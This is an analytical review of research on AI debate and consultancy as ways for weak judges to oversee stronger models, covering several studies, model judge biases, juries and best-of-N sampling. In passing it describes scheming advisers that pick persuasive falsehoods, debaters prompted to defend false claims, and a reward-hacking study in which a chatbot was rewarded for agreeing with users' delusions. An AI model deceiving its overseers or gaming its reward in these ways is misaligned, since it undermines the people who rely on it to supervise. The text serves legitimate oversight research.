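Roger's argument depends on how convincing the judge finds the best case for each answer. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer an 80% chance of being right after hearing the case for it, and gives the wrong answer a 70% chance after hearing the case for that one. In ordinary consultancy, the experimenters choose at random which answer the consultant argues for. Both estimates are above 50%, so the judge accepts whichever answer it hears argued and is right half the time. To do better, it would need the information that correct answers usually get 80% and wrong ones only 70%.

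If the adviser can choose which answer to argue for and is trained to be as convincing as possible, it will learn to argue for the correct answer, because that earns 80% instead of 70%. Users can then take the answer it picks. In Roger's notation, this works whenever c<sub>c</sub> > c<sub>i</sub>, meaning that the best case for the correct answer is even slightly more convincing than the best case for the incorrect one. It works even if the adviser would prefer to deceive, since the training rewards only convincing arguments.

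Roger also described cases in which open consultancy would beat debate. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to each argument varies widely and unpredictably. The honest side will win barely more than half of debates, while in open consultancy an adviser who knows the averages will argue for the truth every time. This example assumes that hearing two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is, which Roger called somewhat unrealistic.

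Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, objected to this assumption. A judge who knows little mathematics might accept an argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and just as readily accept one that it is irrational. The same judge might choose correctly after seeing both. Khan saw no reason to expect true arguments to be more convincing when nobody answers them. If the false argument is more convincing, a scheming adviser who can choose a side will always argue for it, whereas an adviser assigned a side at random will argue for the true answer half the time. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable AI systems, but thought it an open question when and for which tasks this would start to matter.

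A researcher from the earlier consultancy experiments defended random assignment on different grounds. When the adviser chooses which answer to defend, a judge who always agrees scores as well as the adviser, so it's hard to tell how much the supervision contributed. Random assignment gives the judge no information at the start, so any accuracy above 50% comes from the arguments. Roger accepted this as a use for ordinary consultancy. It is a good way to measure how much a judge learns from a debate, but it can't show whether debate improves on the simplest alternative a developer might use.

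Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without training the adviser to be convincing. They used the consultancies in which the assigned answer happened to match the answer the model gave when asked directly, and they scored the judge's verdict instead of the adviser's choice. After Roger commented on their results, they looked for bugs and in July 2024 published corrected figures with higher judge accuracy for open consultancy. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in open debate and open consultancy, and the weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy. Debate therefore no longer led in overall accuracy and kept an advantage only on the questions the adviser got wrong.

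### A critic that may agree

A supervisor most needs help with those wrong answers, and Elasky and colleagues built their May 2026 study around them. The same model plays proposer and critic, and the critic may agree or disagree with the proposer's solution. Neither has to defend an answer it thinks is false, and both can win or both can lose. After two rounds of speeches from both, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution alone.

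The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks from the CodeContests+ collection and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A computer can check the answers to both. A program has to pass hidden tests, and a puzzle solution has to match a hidden grid exactly.

The results are in macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 for right solutions and its F1 for wrong ones, which gives both kinds equal weight. If the judge labels h solutions of one kind correctly and makes e errors in total, its F1 for that kind is 2h/(2h + e). With the larger pair of Qwen models, about 74 in every 100 programs were right. After consultancy, the judge accepted about 16 wrong programs and rejected between three and four right ones. Its F1 was 0.88 for right programs but only 0.51 for wrong ones, an average of about 0.69. After debate, it accepted about nine wrong programs and rejected about as many right ones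 as before. Its F1 rose to 0.92 for right programs and 0.74 for wrong ones, an average of 0.83.

| Problems | Debater and judge | Share each solved alone | Gain from debate over open consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
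| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat this lower figure as the more robust estimate. The study could have missed a benefit of up to about three to five points in the two pairings without a significant gain.

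Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat the mistake. The extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, at least on code. When Elasky and colleagues used it for a second consultant with its own solution, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse.

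*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports its main results in macro-F1. When Elasky and colleagues presented the work on a forum, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments worried that this measure might favour debate. Judges in consultancy tend to agree with the adviser, and macro-F1 penalises a judge who gives mostly one verdict, even if the debate and consultancy judges are both guessing. They replied with a calculation that guessing at the observed rates would produce a gap of only about one point on code. They also published plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code and by about 11 points for both pairs on logic. Debate did improve accuracy, but by less than the main macro-F1 figures suggest.

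### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is on its own, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly a better classifier than the judge. In the gpt-oss pairing it was slightly worse, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. Every debater was better at checking solutions than producing them, so that advantage did not predict which pairings succeeded.

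Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the code. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 78% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

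Two of the published debates show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The smallest possible total for a tree with n nodes is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. The larger Qwen judge, working alone, reran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic named the correct minimum, the judge rederived it, tried a three-node tree that neither debater had mentioned, and found that the program failed.

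The other program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The critic pointed to that case but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge drew up a table that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the data can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. Nobody checked the labels from Claude Opus by hand.

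Elasky and colleagues' own figures also give reason to doubt how much the judges checked. In the successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own score, as one would expect if the judge copied the critic. In the forum post, they concede that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the problems were harder, since a good critic makes mistakes mainly on hard problems.

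If the judges are mostly copying the critic, the format works by replacing a weak checker with a stronger one, and its safety depends on the critic's honesty. The debate proposal is meant for cases where the judge can't assume either debater is honest. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also said that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that work on oversight should test opponents who are trying to beat each other. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial, and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial debates under training. Their post nonetheless presents the results as strong evidence for debate as a form of self-play, which goes too far because no model trained against another.

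An earlier experiment fits the idea that weak judges are the obstacle. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons on code and logic, with GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B as judges. The worst results came from debates between two GPT-5-mini proposers, each defending its own program. The judge endorsed 90% of wrong programs after these debates, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the programs. When both programs were wrong, the judge seemed to treat one of the two confident opponents as necessarily right.

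Elasky and colleagues later attributed this result to errors in the benchmark. In one task, a series of dates had to include both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten dates, but the test's expected answer was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. Faulty tests are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the 90% figure in the February post is for a version of the benchmark that the researchers had already repaired once. Also, at least three of debate's 11 losses were on the logic puzzles, which have no such tests.

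### Rebuttals, prompts and stronger judges

In the May study, the speeches after the critic's first assessment added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and that assessment gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94–99% of cases. With the Claude models, the shorter format cost about $0.76 per logic puzzle instead of $1.55. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one.

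This fits poorly with the proposal, which expects the truth to come out as debaters answer each other and narrow the dispute. But untrained models may be bad at using later rounds. In one debate, a critic traced a correct program, left out a step and declared the program broken. The proposer pointed out the missing step, and the critic repeated the same trace. Training on the judge's verdicts would penalize a critic for making arguments that lose. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to models without such training.

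The size of the gain also depends on the judge. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as judge for the larger Qwen pair, the advantage of debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt as well, it was 1.9 points and no longer significant. Debate scored between 0.83 and 0.85 with every combination of judge and prompt, while consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.82. A critic therefore brought the weak judge up to the level of the strong one, but added little for a judge as capable as the debaters.

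The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to look for an input on which the program failed, which sometimes led the judge to invent one. In one case the proposer and critic both correctly described how a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a bug that the preceding line of code made impossible. Removing these instructions helped the Qwen judge in consultancy but made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because more of its verdicts came back in an unreadable format. A researcher who tries only one prompt could easily overestimate or underestimate what debate adds.

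### The mathematics results

Elasky and colleagues initially left out mathematics because the benchmarks they tried check only the final number. In one pilot debate, the proposer reached the right number by assuming an important step without proof, and the critic accepted the step. The benchmark counts that as a success for the critic, even though the critic missed the gap in the argument.

In June 2026 they added mathematics after all, with more than 700 problems from three collections and corrected answer keys for one of them. The scores are again in macro-F1:

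| Debater and judge | Full debate | Solution and critic's first assessment | Open consultancy | Solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two rows as successes, which makes five out of eight combinations of models and subject. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it saw the solution without any arguments. Debate beat consultancy there because the consultant's defence had misled the judge, a pattern the researchers also noticed in the transcripts. Compared with showing the judge the solution alone, debate is ahead by about five points or more in four of the eight combinations, and about level or behind in the rest. Open consultancy, which Roger proposed as a harder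 baseline, can therefore be easier to beat than the solution alone.

### Biases of model judges

Model judges make some errors that have little to do with the quality of the arguments. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they had written themselves.

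Position bias is the easiest to correct for. If the right answer always came first, a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. Showing each debate in both orders lowers that judge's score to 50%, the same as guessing. Kenton and colleagues found that putting the answers in random order gave the same average accuracy with half the computation. Neither method improves the judge's verdicts. Those that depend on position are still right only half the time, which pulls measured accuracy towards 50%. Kenton and colleagues found that the bias was stronger in debate than in the other protocols, which may be one reason debate rarely beat direct answering.

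Randomising the speaking order is harder when the speakers have different roles. Elasky and colleagues always showed the critic's speech after the proposer's. A judge that favours the last speaker would side with the critic, and the scores would look the same as if the critic had persuaded it. Repeating some debates with the order reversed would show how much the order affects the scores.

Kenton and colleagues limited each turn to 150 words. Such limits control length, but a debater can still fit more claims into the same number of words.

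A judge's bias toward its own style is harder to remove. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as a weaker debater than its general ability suggested, and they suspected that the judges preferred models from their own family. This bias should help both sides equally when two copies of one model debate, but it doesn't cancel out when the judge has to accept or reject a single solution. Elasky and colleagues used a judge from the same family as the debaters in all five of their pairings. Models from the same family may also overlook the same mistakes, and a critic from another family could then raise objections they would miss. When a reader suggested this, Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were likely and planned to test mixed pairings.

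Human judges would share some of these weaknesses. Chats in which AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters suggest that volume sways people too, so word limits also make sense for human judges. People can also defer to a single confident adviser, as judges in the study by Michael and colleagues sometimes did. The order of arguments may sway people as well. A model can judge the same debate in both orders without remembering the first time, but researchers would need a different person for each order.

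Human judges have no model family to favour, and there is less reason to expect them to share the debaters' blind spots. They might also avoid some of the simple mistakes that decided these debates. For example, anyone who reads a four-line program carefully can see whether it has a special rule for zero. On the hidden-story questions, Khan and colleagues found people more accurate than model judges under every protocol. Results with a weak model as judge may therefore understate how much debate would help a patient person with the simpler logic and code problems.

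The opposite could be true of harder code, which most people can't follow. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people with no programming experience judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with models arguing for one or the other. The team dropped the project in that form, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

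## The same debates judged by people and by models

When Khan and colleagues hid a story from the judge, debate helped both people and models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro and colleagues gave people and models the same debates with nothing hidden. People became more accurate, while most models did not. This is the most direct test so far of whether a model can replace the human judge. But the title overstates the contrast, because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, and at least one model improved.

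### How the study worked

The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, exascale computers, images of black holes and molecules that are mirror images of natural ones. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement. They then wrote a true and a false specific statement for each of ten subtopics, making 100 specific pairs in total. For supersonic aircraft, the false general statement is that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. One specific pair is about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded research into them and gave up because they weren't viable.

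Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The prompts told debaters never to concede and to keep to the general statement behind their side, so the debater on the false side had to argue as if no supersonic airliner had ever worked. This second instruction stopped the two sides from agreeing on the facts and arguing over wording, but it also made the dishonest debater defend a bigger falsehood than the question required. In the opening round of one debate, the dishonest side wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," before it had seen the honest side's opening argument, which described Concorde's commercial service.

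Every judge chose between the two specific statements, rated its confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate and then answered again. The study analysed more than 75,000 judgments from models and 507 from people recruited online, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy. The human judges first said which general statement they believed, and the researchers kept the numbers on each side roughly equal.

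The 507 people were spread over five experiments. Only 92 were in the main debate group and 80 in consultancy.

### What people gained

In the main group, right answers rose from 38 to 53 out of 92 (41.3% to 57.6%, p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it.

Consultancy changed more minds than debate but did not improve accuracy. Of the 80 people, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate. A consultant can easily raise confidence without improving accuracy when nobody is there to object.

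Debate probably accounts for less than the full 16-point gain. People who guess should get about half the questions right, so a group that starts at 41% was probably a little unlucky, and some of its members would do better just by guessing again. If the same 23 people had changed their minds regardless of whether they were right, about 13 or 14 would have switched to the right answer and 9 or 10 to the wrong one, for a gain of four points. The final 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing, given only 92 answers.

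Adding two other groups, who read a debate and answered again before joining a panel, gives a better estimate. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105. Across all 324 people, including the main group, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about ten points with a margin of error of about five. This gain is smaller than the headline figure but much less likely to be due to chance.

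Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The 324 people in debate ended about ten points ahead of the 80 in consultancy, but the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helps people with related questions. Another 89 people answered a question on one subtopic, read a debate about it, and then answered a question on a different subtopic within the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The main group finished with almost the same accuracy, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could also have mostly disappeared.

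People were right more often when they were more confident after a debate. In a pooled sample, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among judgments with a confidence of at least 75. A developer could therefore train only on verdicts the judges were sure about, though a threshold of 85 would leave only 28% of the judgments.

### Models with no assigned belief

Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models started from a very different position than the human judges. The five proprietary models got 85–93% of the questions right before reading anything. The table shows how their answers changed. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

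| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, main group | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| People, all three groups | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 |
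| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Among these models, only the change for GPT-5.2 was significant (p = 0.044). The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 came close (p = 0.068).

A judge who is mostly right before a debate has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to abandon. Suppose a judge starts out right on a share a of the questions, then corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share l of its right ones. Its accuracy afterwards is a(1 − l) + (1 − a)c, which is higher than before only if a is below c/(c + l). For the people in the main group, that threshold is 77%. If they had started at 85.3%, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, and changed their minds at the same rates, their accuracy would have fallen to 81.5%, reversing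 the finding in the paper's title.

This calculation is only a rough guide because the rates would change. A well-informed judge holds its right answers more firmly, and the questions it gets wrong are harder. Still, the share of mistakes a judge corrects is a fairer comparison than the change in its accuracy. On that measure, GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models did at least as well as people, and they abandoned right answers less often. Claude Sonnet 4 fits the title best. It abandoned right answers about as often as the main group did and corrected wrong ones about half as often, though 28 wrong answers are too few to be sure of that difference.

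The title also rests on comparing separate tests, because Carro and colleagues tested each judge's change but not the difference between judges. A significant gain for people and a non-significant one for a model don't show that people gained more. By a rough calculation, the difference between the ten-point gain of all 324 people and the loss for Claude Sonnet 4 is too large to be chance, but the difference between people and GPT-5.2 could easily be chance. The margins of error for the models are also wider than they look, because each model judged nearly every question twice, with the arguments in opposite orders.

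The body of the paper makes a weaker claim than its title, calling the results for models "mixed". It suggests that debate works best when the judge is somewhat less capable than the debaters. By this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in capability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit, and the small open models were too weak to follow the arguments. But GPT-5.2 improved, even though it is more capable than Claude Sonnet 4 and so closer to the debaters. The paper also suggests that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks, which fits the results better.

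After the debates, every proprietary model was still far more accurate than the human judges. To check these claims, a developer would do better to ask GPT-5.2, with or without a debate. But the supervisor of a more capable system would not already know the answers. The informative cases are therefore the 14 to 30 questions that each model got wrong at first. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the answer key, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and had no experts check them.

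### Small models that follow the order of the arguments

Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, had the largest drop in accuracy, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, but neither drop was significant.

Gemma seems to have mostly preferred whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second, so it chose the first argument in about 70% of cases. Llama had a similar bias: it was right 83.3% of the time with the true side first, better than before the debate, and 42.4% with the true side second. Much of the fall in these models' average accuracy over both orders comes from a flaw in how they read transcripts, though the average alone makes it look as if dishonest debaters had persuaded them.

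The direction of this bias is hard to predict. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, the debater who spoke second had an advantage when debaters took turns. In the new study, Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

### Assigned beliefs

The models rarely started out wrong, so Carro and colleagues also gave them beliefs. In the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), they presented either the true or the false general statement as the judge's "prior belief" and told the judge to respond "authentically from this perspective". The judge was supposed to base its verdict only on this belief and the debate, not on its general knowledge, but it could change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons.

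With these prompts, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%. That average combines two opposite movements:

| Assigned belief | Right before debate | Right after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 181 of 198 (91.4%) | 185 of 198 (93.4%) | +2.0 points |
| False | 26 of 198 (13.1%) | 16 of 198 (8.1%) | −5.1 points |
| Both | 207 of 396 (52.3%) | 201 of 396 (50.8%) | −1.5 points |

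With debate, one group gave four more right answers and the other gave ten fewer, a net loss of six out of 396. Debate therefore moved both groups further towards the belief they had been given. Neither shift is significant on its own, but the model judges shifted the same way in all seven panel set-ups, where they read the debate before talking to each other.

Consultancy had the opposite effect. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it was assigned the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it was assigned the false one. A judge that often defers to its consultant will drift towards 50% from either direction. In a debate, the judge always hears someone defend its assigned belief and can use those arguments to justify keeping it.

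This looks like confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, but the model may simply have been playing its assigned role. GPT-5.2 is the clearest example. With no assigned belief, reading the debates raised its accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. When it was assigned the false belief, reading the same debates lowered its accuracy from 16.7% to 5.6%. The arguments were evidently good enough to lead this model to the truth, but it responded to them differently when told to hold the false belief. Carro and colleagues accept that their prompt's instructions to stay in character and to revise the belief may conflict, so some of the results may reflect how a model balances instructions.

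A model judge told to believe something false is a poor stand-in for a person who is mistaken about it, because people follow their general beliefs less consistently. Their answers to the specific question matched their general belief 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models given a belief in the system prompt. Among people in the main group who started with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after the debate.

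Some models dropped their assigned belief more readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% overall, and from 3.5% to 20.2% when it was assigned the false belief. GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain is almost identical to that of the 324 people, who also started near 50%. This is further evidence against the claim in the paper's title, though dropping an assigned belief isn't the same as correcting a mistake.

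For the three small models, the researchers also tried to change beliefs by editing the models' internal activity, using a method called persona capping. They had a model answer questions as a character, such as an astronomer or someone with a lifelong fear of flying, and compared its internal activity with that of the ordinary assistant. The average difference gives a direction v. While the model reads the debate, the method replaces its internal state h with h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0), where h · v measures how far the state points in the character's direction. If h · v is below a threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ. Otherwise, h stays the same.

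With persona capping alone, the models' answers matched the intended belief only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the system prompt alone and 79% for capping combined with the prompt and a demographic profile. Capping also seems to have damaged Gemma's knowledge. Gemma's accuracy before the debate was 59–66% with characters chosen to hold the true beliefs, but 72.3% with no character. Debate did not significantly improve accuracy under any of these methods.

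### Panels of judges

A group of judges might correct the mistakes of a single judge, and there is also a theoretical case for using juries in debate. Carro and colleagues tested panels of people, panels of models and mixed panels.

The study's best human result came from voting. The researchers took 216 people who had already judged debates and sorted them into 72 groups of three, so that everyone in a group had seen the same debate. The majority answer was correct in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

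These gains of 19 points are larger than those of individuals, but arithmetic accounts for the difference. If three people are each right with probability p, independently of each other, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore raises accuracy that is above 50% and lowers accuracy that is below it. A rise from 45.4% to 58.4% for individuals becomes a rise from 43.1% to 62.5% for majorities, which matches the study's figures exactly. The individuals in these groups did gain 13 points. Voting made this small advantage more useful, but the larger gain is not independent evidence that debate works, because it comes from the same people's answers.

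Talking to each other did not make people more accurate. In groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person deliberated with two models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

Each model panel had three or seven judges. The researchers assigned each judge either the true or the false belief, so that one belief had a majority of one. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the majority verdict was right in 95.5% of cases when most judges had the true belief and in 12.1% when most had the false one. The average, 53.8%, mainly reflects this split. Seven copies did no better than three, which is unsurprising for the same reason. A larger jury helps when its members make different mistakes, but these judges were copies of one model, and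 those in a false majority shared the same error.

Deliberation made the copies conform. Judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found the same tendency in groups of models that confer to solve problems. The models often switched from right to wrong answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and groups could become less accurate even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

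Requiring the three-judge panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. These were 4.1% of panels, so they could account for at most about four of the five percentage points lost. In practice, a developer could send such cases to a person.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that wrong answers may be more persuasive than right ones when the judges are all copies of the same model. In panels of three, minority judges gave in to the majority 25.8% of the time when their belief was true and 17.7% of the time when it was false. This difference would count against the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute if it were reliable, but it was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and a prompt assigned the beliefs on both sides.

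Mixed panels did better. Their judges came from five different models, and each had a demographic profile as well as a belief. In panels of seven, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Minority judges with the false belief now gave in more often than those with the true one (27.8% against 11.1%).

The gain from mixed panels may come from different models catching each other's errors, as supporters of juries hope, or from models abandoning their assigned roles. Some models were worse at keeping to a false belief, and the assigned beliefs took hold least well among the false-belief judges in mixed panels. A single judge that drops its role can bring the correct facts into the discussion, and the others already know those facts. The study can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of the demographic profiles, and it didn't test voting in mixed panels, the natural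 comparison with its best human result.

### A study in which model judges did better than people

An earlier study seems to suggest the opposite. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for and against claims about COVID-19, such as that infected people without symptoms carry as much virus as people with symptoms. About half the human judges held mainstream views, while the rest believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

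The researchers then asked GPT-4o to judge in the role of these people. Its prompt contained a participant's age, gender, politics, religion and other details, and their answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. With a persona, GPT-4o was right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona.

The two studies agree about the effect on people. In the published version, debate was 4–10% ahead of consultancy for human judges across COVID-19 and climate claims. As in the newer study, consultancy made people overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved people's score from 0.272 to 0.231, slightly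 better than that baseline, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, much worse than the baseline.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is not entirely fair, because the researchers chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 people who had already judged consultancies, picking them for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. That selection can't explain why models with personas beat people, since it should have helped the people.

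Several differences could explain why assigned beliefs did so little harm in the COVID-19 study. Its personas included general opinions on the pandemic, many of them unrelated to the claim under debate, whereas Carro and colleagues gave their judges a false statement that pointed directly to the wrong answer. They also told the judges not to rely on general knowledge. The persona prompt had no such rule, so GPT-4o could use what it knew about COVID-19. The debaters in the COVID-19 study also had web sources that the judge couldn't see, so they could offer the judge more than the debaters in the newer study could.

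The personas may not have caused the improvement. The persona prompt also contained rules about evidence that the plain prompt lacked. It told the judge to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a source address, and to challenge claims without a proper citation. These rules could easily make a judge more accurate, and they are a likelier explanation for GPT-4o getting more medical claims right than a persona that believes in hydroxychloroquine. Testing the evidence rules without the persona would settle the matter, but Rahman and colleagues did not report that test.

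The personas also didn't make the model judge more like the people it imitated. When GPT-4o judged the same debates as people, it reached the same verdict as the person 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. The researchers compared these figures with 50%, but two judges who are both usually right will agree more often than that even if their errors are unrelated. If one is right 70.1% of the time and the other 78.5%, they will agree in about 61% of cases. That is the expected agreement between people and the model with a persona; for the model without one, it is 58%. On this rough calculation, the plain model agreed with people ten points more often than its accuracy alone would predict, and the model with a persona only about five points more often.

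## Picking the best of many samples in place of training

Training debaters is expensive, and a training run can fail for reasons unrelated to the protocol, such as badly chosen settings. Researchers therefore look for inference-only experiments that hint at what training would do. They can measure debates between existing models without further training, sample many arguments and keep the ones that win, or improve the debaters' prompts instead of their weights.

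The most thorough attempt to replace training with sampling is *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment. They found that adding a critic often made the proposer's selected answers more accurate, but that making the critic better at winning did not measurably improve accuracy further.

### What each method can reveal

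Statistics from untrained debates describe the start of training. If the proposer wins more often when its answer is right, training on the judge's verdicts will at first push the proposer towards right answers. But debaters change as they train, and the judge may respond differently to their later arguments. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the critic often conceded at first but rarely by the end.

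Repeated sampling also imitates the pressure to win. A researcher draws many arguments from one model, keeps those the judge prefers and checks whether they are also the better arguments. This can expose weaknesses in the judge that ordinary debates rarely reveal, but it can't find behaviour that the model almost never produces. Training sometimes can, because a mild form of a trick earns slightly more reward and becomes common, and then stronger forms begin to appear.

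Prompt optimisation changes the model's instructions. Reedi and colleagues' tournament of debating prompts was one example. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had one model do a task and another read the results and scores, then rewrite the first model's instructions. In one of their three tests, the score rewarded a chatbot for agreeing with users' delusions, but only if those users trusted AI. This strategy appeared explicitly in the optimised prompts, while a model trained on the same score rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. Training also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model as prompt optimisation.

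A new instruction can make a rare behaviour common at once, which sampling can't do, but a model has to write that instruction first. The models that wrote the prompts for Biddulph and Carroll seemed to avoid suggesting ways to exploit the score until the researchers asked for them. In two of the three tests, no prompt fully matched training. None of the tests involved debate, but similar avoidance in debate would lead researchers to overestimate how honest trained debaters would be.

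### The arithmetic of best-of-N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability that best-of-N returns a particular answer y from n draws. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and G(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, then

P<sub>n</sub>(y) = F(y)<sup>n</sup> − G(y)<sup>n</sup>

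The first term is the chance that none of the n draws beats y. This includes cases in which every draw is worse than y, so the second term subtracts those. If a model gives only two answers, each equally often, best-of-2 returns the better one 75% of the time and best-of-10 returns it 99.9% of the time.

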